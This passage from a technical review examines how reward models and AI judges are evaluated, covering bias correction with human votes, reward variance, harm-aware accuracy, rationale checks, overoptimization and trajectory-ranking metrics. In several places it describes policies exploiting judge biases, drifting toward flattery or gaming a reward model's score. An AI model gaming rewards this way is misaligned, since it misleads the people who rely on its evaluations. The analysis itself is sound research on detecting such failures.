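The first average is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias. If the human-rated comparisons are a random sample of the same kind as the rest, the judge's average error cancels, whatever caused it. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

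Suppose an AI judge alone rates 10,000 comparisons for a policy, and both the judge and people rate another 300. The policy's win rate is 62% on both sets according to the judge, but 55% on the 300 according to people. The correction is therefore −7 points, which lowers the estimate from 62% to 55%.

How precise this is depends on how often the judge and the people agree. At 75% agreement, they disagree on a quarter of the comparisons. To produce a 7-point gap, the judge must wrongly favour the policy in 16% of comparisons and wrongly reject it in 9%. The difference $s - \tilde{s}$ is then −1, +1 or 0, and its variance is $0.25 - 0.07^2 = 0.2451$. The standard error is

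$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.2451}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. The 300 human votes alone give $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/300}$, also 2.9 points, so the 10,000 AI verdicts have added nothing. At 90% agreement the variance of the difference falls to 0.0951 and the standard error to 1.8 points.

A refined version avoids wasting a weak judge. It takes a weighted average of $\hat{\theta}$ and the plain human average, giving $\hat{\theta}$ a weight of

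$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, \tilde{s})}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.49 at 75% agreement and 0.80 at 90%. With the best weight, the variance is never higher than that of the human votes alone.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error at 75% agreement | Standard error at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI verdicts alone | 62% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
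| 300 human votes alone | 55% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Judge with correction | 55% | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Judge with weighted correction | 55% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |

The uncorrected judge has the smallest standard error but the worst estimate. More AI verdicts would not reduce the corrected estimate's standard error much. With 100,000 verdicts at 90% agreement, it would still be about 1.8 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 human votes.

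To validate a predictor, a researcher needs a separate correction for each policy, since the judge may favour some policies more than others. Nine policies with 300 votes each would take 2,700 votes. These votes also give an estimate of $J - H$ for each policy, which the researcher can plot against the predictor. If the judge's bias rises with the predictor, part of the predictor's apparent success comes from errors it shares with the judge. But with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, the estimates would be too noisy to recover much of the ranking of Frick and colleagues' nine policies, whose Arena Scores have a spread equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points of win rate between near-equals. The correction also moves the judge only towards the raters' votes, including any mistakes in them.

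### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any correction of this kind can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts, the AI verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The judge's verdicts explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in human votes, and only more human votes can reduce the uncertainty from the rest. The limit applies to every unbiased estimator that uses random samples of yes-or-no verdicts and ignores the content of the prompts. In the example, the limit is 1.3 at 75% agreement and 2.8 at 90%.

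The paper's subtitle, *LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, refers to a special case in which the policy's true score is its share of successes, and the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the policy succeeds. Then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. High agreement means little here. If a policy answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that called every answer correct would agree with the truth 90% of the time but provide no information. These conditions fit a new model that is better at a task than its judge, but not the worked example, where the score is 55% and agreement is far higher. The example's factor of 2.8 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

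For comparisons between similar policies, disagreement among people sets a more relevant limit. Suppose two randomly chosen people agree on a comparison with probability $A$ and the policies are evenly matched. The best possible judge would predict exactly what share of people prefer each response, but not how a particular person will vote. Its $\rho^2$ would be $2A - 1$, which limits the factor to $1/(2-2A)$. With the agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues cite, the limit is only 1.4 to 2.2. A yes-or-no judge could agree with single votes at most 76% to 87% of the time, so the 90% in the example would require more consistent raters or several votes per comparison.

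Dorner and colleagues found similar figures when they calculated the limit from real verdicts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, and a judge could at most nearly double the effective sample, which happened for some models. On MMLU with yes-or-no verdicts, the effective sample could more than double only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Earlier applications of the method rarely increased the effective sample by more than 50%. Larger increases are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is enough data to train a specialized judge.

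Halving the number of human votes is still worthwhile, particularly since relying on the judge's verdicts alone is dangerous. Agreement of 90% allows a bias of up to 10 points in either direction, so two policies could differ by almost 20 points and be ranked in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks policies against its own answers. Policies A and B both get those 70 right, and of the other 30, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. On those 30, the judge marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, so it gives A 90 and B 80, when their true scores are 80 and 90.

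### Reusing a correction for a new policy

Collecting new human votes for every policy is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan tested when labels from one policy can correct the judge's scores for another. Their method takes a small sample of responses from a base policy, each with a judge score $S$ and a trusted label $Y$, and learns a function $f$ that converts scores into expected labels. For example, if responses with a score of 80 have an average label of 0.6, $f$ converts 80 to 0.6. The simplest version requires only that $f$ never decrease as the score rises. Another version also uses the response's length to correct for a judge's bias toward long answers.

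The conversion may fail for a new policy even if the prompts stay the same. A policy trained to write longer answers might get scores of 80 for responses that deserve only 0.5. For a new policy $\pi'$, the error in the estimated average is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y - f]$$

Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect a few trusted labels for the new policy and test whether the average of $Y - f$ is zero. If the average clearly differs from zero, the developer should learn a new conversion or make no claim about the policy's average quality.

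The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies. The conversion carried over to a clone of the base policy, a larger model and a version with a different system prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, its scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test detected the error. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. The 95% confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

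These results come from an easier problem than validating a reward model. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can imitate an expensive one, which may share its biases. None of the policies had been optimized against a reward model, and the conversion is likely to fail for a policy that has learned to exploit a bias the reward model shares with the judge. The unhelpful policy was also much worse than the others, which makes its failure easy to detect. If $Y - f$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, and a shift of 0.03 would usually go undetected, even though it could easily change the order of two similar policies.

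Passing the test also doesn't make the judge better at choosing among responses to one prompt, because a conversion that always rises with the judge's score keeps the same response on top. When Landesberg applied such a conversion to his five judges, their overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

### Ranking policies without human labels

If several judges compare the same policies, researchers can estimate which judges are reliable from the verdicts alone. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that judge $k$ prefers policy $i$ to policy $j$ is

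$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the quality of policy $i$ and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. When two policies differ by 1, a judge with $\gamma = 2$ picks the better one 88% of the time and a judge with $\gamma = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. The method finds the qualities and sensitivities that make all the recorded verdicts most probable together. A judge whose verdicts follow the common ranking gets a high $\gamma$ and more influence, and one whose verdicts look random gets a $\gamma$ near zero. Between nearly equal policies, a verdict from the first of these two judges carries 16 times as much information as one from the second.

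In simulations, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true qualities about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary model, which gives all judges equal weight, contained them less often, and even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the extra data shrank the intervals around a biased estimate. Xu and colleagues also report better agreement with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

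The simulated judges followed the model exactly. The model assumes that verdicts are independent given the policies' qualities, so judges may have different error rates, but their errors must not be correlated. If five judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in about 90% of comparisons. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 75% of the time, yet the judges look highly reliable because they agree perfectly.

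If all judges share the same taste for long answers, the model's fit can't be used to detect it. Suppose every judge responds to $q_i + \beta \ell_i$, where $q_i$ is the quality that people care about, $\ell_i$ is the typical length of the policy's answers and $\beta$ is the same for all judges. Setting $s_i = q_i + \beta \ell_i$ fits the verdicts perfectly, so the method counts length as quality. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that $\gamma$ measures sensitivity relative to the learned ranking and should not be read as correctness. If $\beta$ varied between judges, the model might fit visibly worse, which would at least suggest a problem. Collecting more verdicts or choosing comparisons better doesn't correct a shared bias. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), when the ranking model ignored the judge's bias, a better choice of comparisons raised the share of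 top models found only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Even a bad judge can be useful. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because one can reverse its verdicts, though it takes labels to know which ones to reverse. On RewardBench 2, Li combined 174 reward models and used half of the labelled comparisons to learn how much to trust them. The combination gave better probability estimates than the five most accurate reward models, with an average log loss of 0.006 compared with 0.013. Li's theory assumes that judges err independently given the right answer.

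As with golden models, judges that differ in both base model and training data are less likely to share errors, and the panel should exclude the reward models under study. This may not be enough, since *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that the literature finds judges from different families erring in the same directions. A few hundred human votes on the same comparisons would reveal a large shared bias towards one policy, unless the voters share it.

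## Predictors that go beyond test accuracy

Studies have usually tested some form of accuracy as the predictor of a reward model's performance. Accuracy ignores how far apart the reward model's scores are and whether the policy would ever write the test responses. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 propose predictors that use some of this information.

### Reward variance

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives them all nearly the same score.

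| Response | Golden reward | Compressed scores | Scores with one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

The compressed scores have an accuracy of 100% and the swapped ones 67%. To see how fast each would improve the policy, consider the simplest kind of policy, which stores a separate number $z_y$ for each response and writes $y$ with a probability proportional to $e^{z_y}$. Without a KL penalty, training changes these numbers at the rate

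$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the policy's responses. Training favours a response only to the extent that its score beats this average. The golden reward therefore starts to rise at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(r^*(y)-\bar r^*\big)$$

which is 0.0011 for the compressed scores and 0.028 for the swapped ones. The less accurate reward model improves the policy 25 times faster at first.

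Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the separation between scores by the reward variance, the average of $(r(y)-\bar r)^2$ over the policy's responses to a prompt. In the example it is 0.00007 for the compressed scores and 0.17 for the swapped ones. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

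$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes the minimum training time 10 times longer. The result holds for the golden reward as well as for the reward model's own score. But it is only a lower bound, so low variance guarantees slow training while high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

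Multiplying the compressed scores by 50 makes them equivalent to the golden reward, and Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. However, if a reward model's scores differ a lot between prompts but hardly at all between responses to the same prompt, a single scaling factor can't correct both. GRPO, a relative of PPO, usually rescales the scores for each prompt separately, which should reduce the problem.

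A second theorem shows that accuracy alone guarantees little. For any initial policy of the simple kind above, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it fairly quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and ranks the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, it might order only 0.2% of the pairs correctly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, though Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable.

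To test the theory, they used ArmoRM as the golden model and a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the initial policy. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then trained policies with RLOO, three times for each reward model.

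| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Place by golden gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

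The last column ranks the gains after one pass through the training prompts. This ranking is derived from the published rank correlations, which are consistent only with this order. Variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the golden gain, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The evidence for variance as a practical predictor is weaker than these figures suggest. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlation for variance was 0.71. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses also rank the five ordinary reward models identically. Only the compressed model separates the two predictors, and the researchers built it for that purpose. A developer choosing among ordinary reward models might learn just as much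 by measuring accuracy on the policy's responses. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses would have been a poor guide, since the ordinary reward model with the highest accuracy on them produced the smallest gain.

ArmoRM had a variance of 0.256, lower than any of the five reward models trained on its labels. In the first couple of passes, training against one of those reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training against ArmoRM directly. NDR can therefore exceed 1 early in training, but it may fall later, because Razin and colleagues found that the golden reward levels off sooner with a learned reward model and may then decline.

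High variance can also come from large, confident errors. In another experiment with four public reward models and several initial policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. The score it gave rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for the golden reward to rise with it. Which of the four models was best depended on the initial policy. The theory allows this because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. This might contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found under PPO, though they didn't measure variance. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

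### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues ask which reward model errors slow a policy's improvement. They classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, using the fact that training favours responses that are both common and scored above the policy's average.

Underrating the mediocre response helped in the simulation because it changed which response training favored. The policy initially wrote the best response (worth 1) 5% of the time and the mediocre one (worth 0.8) 50% of the time, and its average reward was 0. Training raises a response's $z$ at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With the golden rewards, the initial rate is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ for the best response and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response gains faster. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average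 falls to −0.9. The rate for the best response then becomes $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$, and the rate for the mediocre one becomes $0.5 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$.

The same mechanism makes it harmful to give a bad response a middling score. If the policy produces that response often and it scores above average, it can delay the policy's improvement even when the best response scores higher. Giving a bad response the top score is worse, because the policy may then settle on it permanently.

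Errors are mostly benign if the response scores below the policy's average, because training makes such a response rarer. The exception is when the best response scores below average, because the policy then fails to learn it. Shang and colleagues also count errors on very rare responses as benign, but their proof covers only a limited training time. In the simplest case, each additional unit of training time lowers the maximum probability the proof allows for those responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A policy that trains for long enough can still find a rare response with an inflated score, as in the flattering nonsense example.

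Since nobody can sort errors this way without golden rewards, the researchers propose harm-aware accuracy (HAcc), which forgives errors that look benign. Each test item has a preferred response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y_1^-, \ldots, y_K^-$. Ordinary accuracy counts the item as correct if $y^+$ has the highest score. HAcc counts it as correct if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) \;<\; \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar{r}\,\}$$

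where $\bar r$ is the average score of ten responses that the policy writes to the same prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 1.0 and two rejected responses 1.4 and 0.2. Ordinary accuracy counts an error because 1.4 is higher than 1.0. If the policy's responses average 2.0, HAcc does not count the error, because training would move the policy away from all three responses. If the policy's responses average 0.5, HAcc counts the error, because training would favour the response that scored 1.4. The same reward model can therefore have a different HAcc for each policy.

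HAcc can overstate a reward model's quality. It is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and a reward model that scores all the rejected responses below the policy's average gets 100%, regardless of how it orders the test responses. If the preferred response in the example were excellent, the reward model would discourage a response that the policy should learn to give.

In Shang and colleagues' experiment with 13 reward models and four language models (1 to 3 billion parameters), HAcc usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the golden gain than ordinary accuracy did. Picking the reward model with the highest HAcc also gave a gain closer to the best available than picking by ordinary accuracy. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4, and with 13 reward models a correlation must be about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. A version that gave more weight to responses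 the policy was likely to write did not consistently improve the results.

These correlations are low even though the test favoured accuracy in two ways. ArmoRM, the golden model, supplied both the test labels and the final grades, and the test prompts came from the policy's own training set. When the researchers instead used RewardBench 2, with its responses relabelled by ArmoRM, all versions of accuracy predicted much worse, with negative correlations. Since ArmoRM supplied the labels in both tests, the difference must come from the prompts and responses, not from a disagreement about what counts as good.

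HAcc also did better than ordinary accuracy with GPT models as judges and with a Skywork model as the golden model, though the researchers tried the Skywork model for only one of the four language models. The GPT check matters more because a GPT judge is less closely related to the reward models than another golden model would be, and six of the 13 reward models belonged to the same Skywork series.

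All of these runs were short, with two passes through the prompts and a small learning rate. Overoptimization may not have had time to appear, so the study mostly measures which reward models produce early gains. Accuracy could matter more in longer training.

A separate experiment by Shang and colleagues supports the idea that middling rewards can trap a policy. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, awarding half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both constraints could teach the policy both, but in the setting they highlight, this worked in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither.

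### Agreement on reasons

When a reward model writes a rationale before its verdict, the rationale is another kind of evidence. In an example from *R-Align*, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason is that the reply uses a bulleted list. The paper calls such verdicts spuriously correct. A policy trained against this reward model could learn to write lists instead of kinder replies.

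Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge responses, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Each was then used as the reward model in PPO training of a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the performance of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

To explain the difference, the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference rationale for each comparison and check whether the reward model's rationale identified the same decisive points. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with written comments from human raters, Gemini combined those comments into the reference. On the other two, it received only the correct label and had to justify it. The resulting F-Score is the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

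$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious share})$$

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar accuracies on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%, but 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Their F-Scores are therefore 44.5% and 30.6%.

Across the reward models in the study, the F-Score on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' average results, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. The study apparently calculated these correlations from seven reward models, since the published scores of six, together with RRM-32B, reproduce both figures if the policy trained against RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the F-Score's advantage comes from the collapse of the policy trained against that one model.

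The remaining six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and the researchers had trained two of them to give rationales that match the references. Those two produced the best policies, which shows that the training method is promising but is weaker evidence that the F-Score would rank unrelated reward models correctly. Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts lowered its F-Score from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy's average rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4.

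The substitute for golden reward is an average of eight tests, five of which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. For the best policy, all of the improvement came from the three conversational tests, which AI judges grade, and the other five results fell slightly. Gemini's criteria for a good reason may resemble what those judges reward. The researchers compared Gemini's checks with human ones and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but on only 53 rationales, all from Qwen3-14B. They also acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid reasons. A written rationale may also not reflect what determined the verdict, in which case a reward model could learn to give better reasons without becoming harder to exploit.

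### Overoptimization as the target

PPO results depend on the algorithm and its settings, so a test designed to predict one set of results may fail for another. Kim and colleagues therefore tried in 2025 to predict how severely a reward model leads to overoptimization on mathematics problems. Written as a formula, their measure is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f(x)$ is the curve of correct answers under best-of-n, $g(x)$ the curve of the reward model's score, $x$ the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ the largest $x$ tested. Suppose that $f(x) = x(1-0.3x)$, $g(x) = x(1-0.1x)$ and $k = 2.4$. The area between the curves is 0.92 and the area under $f$ is 1.50, so $\gamma$ is about 0.62. A value of 0 would mean that the score tracks correctness exactly. The absolute value means that a score that rises too slowly counts as much against a reward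 model as one that rises too fast.

Across 14 reward models, $\gamma$ correlated strongly with the share of correct answers under best-of-64. This correlation is partly true by construction, because the best-of-64 result on the same problems is essentially one point on the curve $f$. The correlation with PPO results is more informative, and there too $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variance.

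Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored responses for each reward model. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a test that would predict $\gamma$ with fewer scored responses. The table shows how much of the variance in $\gamma$ some of these designs explained for two policies.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 3% | 1% |
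| Written by a person | One, from a random model | 25% | 22% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early GPT-4 | 18% | 12% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Gemma2-27B | 50% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Qwen1.5-7B | 68% | 45% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 94% | 80% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 94% | 84% |

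Removing stylistic differences between human and machine solutions helped most. Taking the wrong solutions from varied models also helped, presumably because a test with a single source measures how well a reward model detects that source's patterns. Using several wrong solutions helped further, consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a better predictor when there are more responses per prompt.

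Designs that predicted $\gamma$ better also tended to predict PPO results better up to a point, beyond which the relation reversed. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark without making $\gamma$ the goal.

A likely explanation for the reversal is that $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n, so a test tuned to predict $\gamma$ is also tuned to best-of-n. The results for the scoring rules the researchers compared are consistent with this. One rule gives credit only if every correct solution scores above every wrong one, and the other averages over all pairs. The strict rule predicted $\gamma$ and best-of-n results better, but its correlation with PPO results was relatively low, perhaps because PPO learns from all the responses it samples, while best-of-n keeps only one. Part of the reversal could still be chance, because they compared all 16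 designs on the same 14 reward models.

### The cost of evaluating for each policy

Reward variance and HAcc both depend on the policy, and Kim and colleagues' finding depends on the training algorithm. A public leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't account for differences in policy or algorithm. The F-Score doesn't use the policy, but the 0.947 figure comes from one initial policy trained with one algorithm, and nobody knows whether it would hold for others.

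For a developer with one policy, the extra work is modest. Shang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and a developer who does the same can reuse the 5,000 responses for every candidate reward model. Reward variance requires no labels. HAcc requires labelled comparisons, preferably on the prompts that the developer will use for training, and existing public benchmarks don't supply those. Both measurements describe the policy at the start of training. The policy's average score and the spread of its scores change as it trains, so a developer may have to repeat the measurements between stages.

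Validating such a predictor takes far more work, because a study has to cover combinations of reward models, policies and algorithms. Shang and colleagues used a single main algorithm and still needed 156 training runs, three for each combination of four language models and 13 reward models. Grading the results was feasible because a golden model did most of it. Correcting an AI judge with 300 human votes for each of the 52 combinations would take 15,600 votes, and the result would still apply only to small models after short training.

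## Checks that need no substitute for the true reward

Nearly every study so far has needed a golden model, an answer key, voters or an AI judge to grade the trained policies. Some methods skip this grading and use only what a developer already has, such as preference data, demonstrations of good behaviour or several reward models trained on the same data. Each method relies instead on an assumption about what people want or how reward models fail.

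### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It measures how well a reward function reproduces a person's ranking of trajectories, which are records of an agent's behaviour from start to finish. For each pair that the person has compared, one adds up the reward along both trajectories and checks which total is higher. Let $P$ be the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ those that only the person ranks equal. Then

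$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

In one example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the gamble make six pairs. The reward function puts only this pair in the wrong order, so TAC is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

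Without ties, TAC equals twice the accuracy minus 1. For a chatbot, where a trajectory is a response, TAC is test accuracy on another scale and has the same weaknesses as a predictor. It also assumes, as test accuracy does, that the person's ranking expresses what the person wants. The main addition is Muslimani and colleagues' recommendation that the trajectories ranked for the test show very different behaviour. They obtained such trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions.

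In a test of TAC, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game. They picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time with TAC and 65% of the time without it. But the "expert" ranking behind TAC came from the game's own measure of success, so the study shows only that TAC can convey a known objective.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgment. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and chose the better clip in each. Eleven other practitioners then each tuned the eight weights of a reward function, six of them using the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) and five working without it. Agents trained on the reward functions tuned with TAC landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20%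 for the others (p = 0.042). The mean and standard error for the group without TAC are both 0.20. With five people, that is possible only if one reward function worked almost every time and the other four almost never, so one more or one fewer successful reward function would have changed the group's average by about 20 points.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues also turned a smooth version of TAC into a training objective. Reward models trained on it matched or beat ordinary ones in three simulated tasks. The researchers prove that, in the limit where the smooth version becomes TAC, label errors don't change the best solution as long as people label each pair correctly more often than not. The proof covers occasional inattention, but not a bias that leads most people to choose the worse option. A developer who trains on TAC needs comparisons that weren't used in training to use it as a check.

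Whether TAC predicts which agent will turn out better is a separate question, which Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested most directly in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. A language model wrote ten reward functions at a time for a racing game, and the researchers trained agents only on the five with the highest TAC. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, and it agreed with human players on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the players agreed with one another (79%). The researchers later checked how well TAC forecast GPT-4.1's choice between two trained agents. It did comfortably better than guessing only when computed from about 100 preferences. The filter had used a few dozen at most, and they concluded that it had probably contributed little. Even 100 may be too few, because the forecast comparisons included those used to compute TAC.

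Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used TAC to grade reward functions for simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic control. For one insulin objective, a reward function written directly by a language model had a TAC of 0.27, and one produced by their own method had 0.85. The researchers ranked 500 trajectories using a known true reward function rather than human judgment, so TAC here measures how far a reward function is from the true one, as EPIC does. They avoided training policies because that takes a lot of computation in these simulators, so the results don't show whether a higher TAC meant better policies. The trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward function, so they may not include the behaviour that a flawed one would encourage.

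### A chain of ever better policies

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate an excellent reward model from a decent one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) tests a reward model on a longer ranking, which an algorithm generates from the preference data:

1. Estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving like the expert who produced the preferred trajectories. The algorithm raises the values of the expert's actions relative to those of a learning policy, shifts that policy towards high-valued actions, and repeats.
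2. Train a first policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it in steps, using
$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^E(s,a)/\alpha}$$
where $\alpha$ controls the size of each step, until it behaves like the expert. Keep $K$ policies spread evenly along the way.
4. Run all $K$ policies from the starting state of each comparison and add up the rewards that the reward model under test gives them.
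5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of the policies and their order in the chain, and average it over the starting states.

Nobody has to train a policy on the reward model, and one chain serves for any number of candidates.

Wang, Ou and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent needs a key to reach its goal, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. They built five reward functions of decreasing quality for each task.

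| Reward function | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1.00 |

PPAC put the reward functions in the intended order, while TAC could not separate the first four. But every comparison set a fully trained agent against a half-trained one, and almost any sensible reward function will order such a pair correctly. Muslimani and colleagues advise against such uniform data, so a fairer test would have given TAC more varied trajectories. The intended order also reflects how the researchers built the functions, not how well agents trained on them performed. If the small bonus leaves the best policy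 unchanged, a score of 0.64 is too harsh.

PPAC assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one policy that is optimal under the true reward function. This held by design in the experiments, because the "expert" was an agent trained on that function. In chatbot data, a preferred response is only the better of two, often from the same model, and it might lose the next comparison. If people tend to prefer flattery, the chain leads towards flattery, and a reward model that gives flattery high rewards scores near 1.

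Even an optimal expert would not supply everything the method needs. If one knew $Q^E$ exactly, and how actions change the state, one could calculate the golden reward function directly:

$$r^*(s,a) = Q^E(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^E(s')\big]$$

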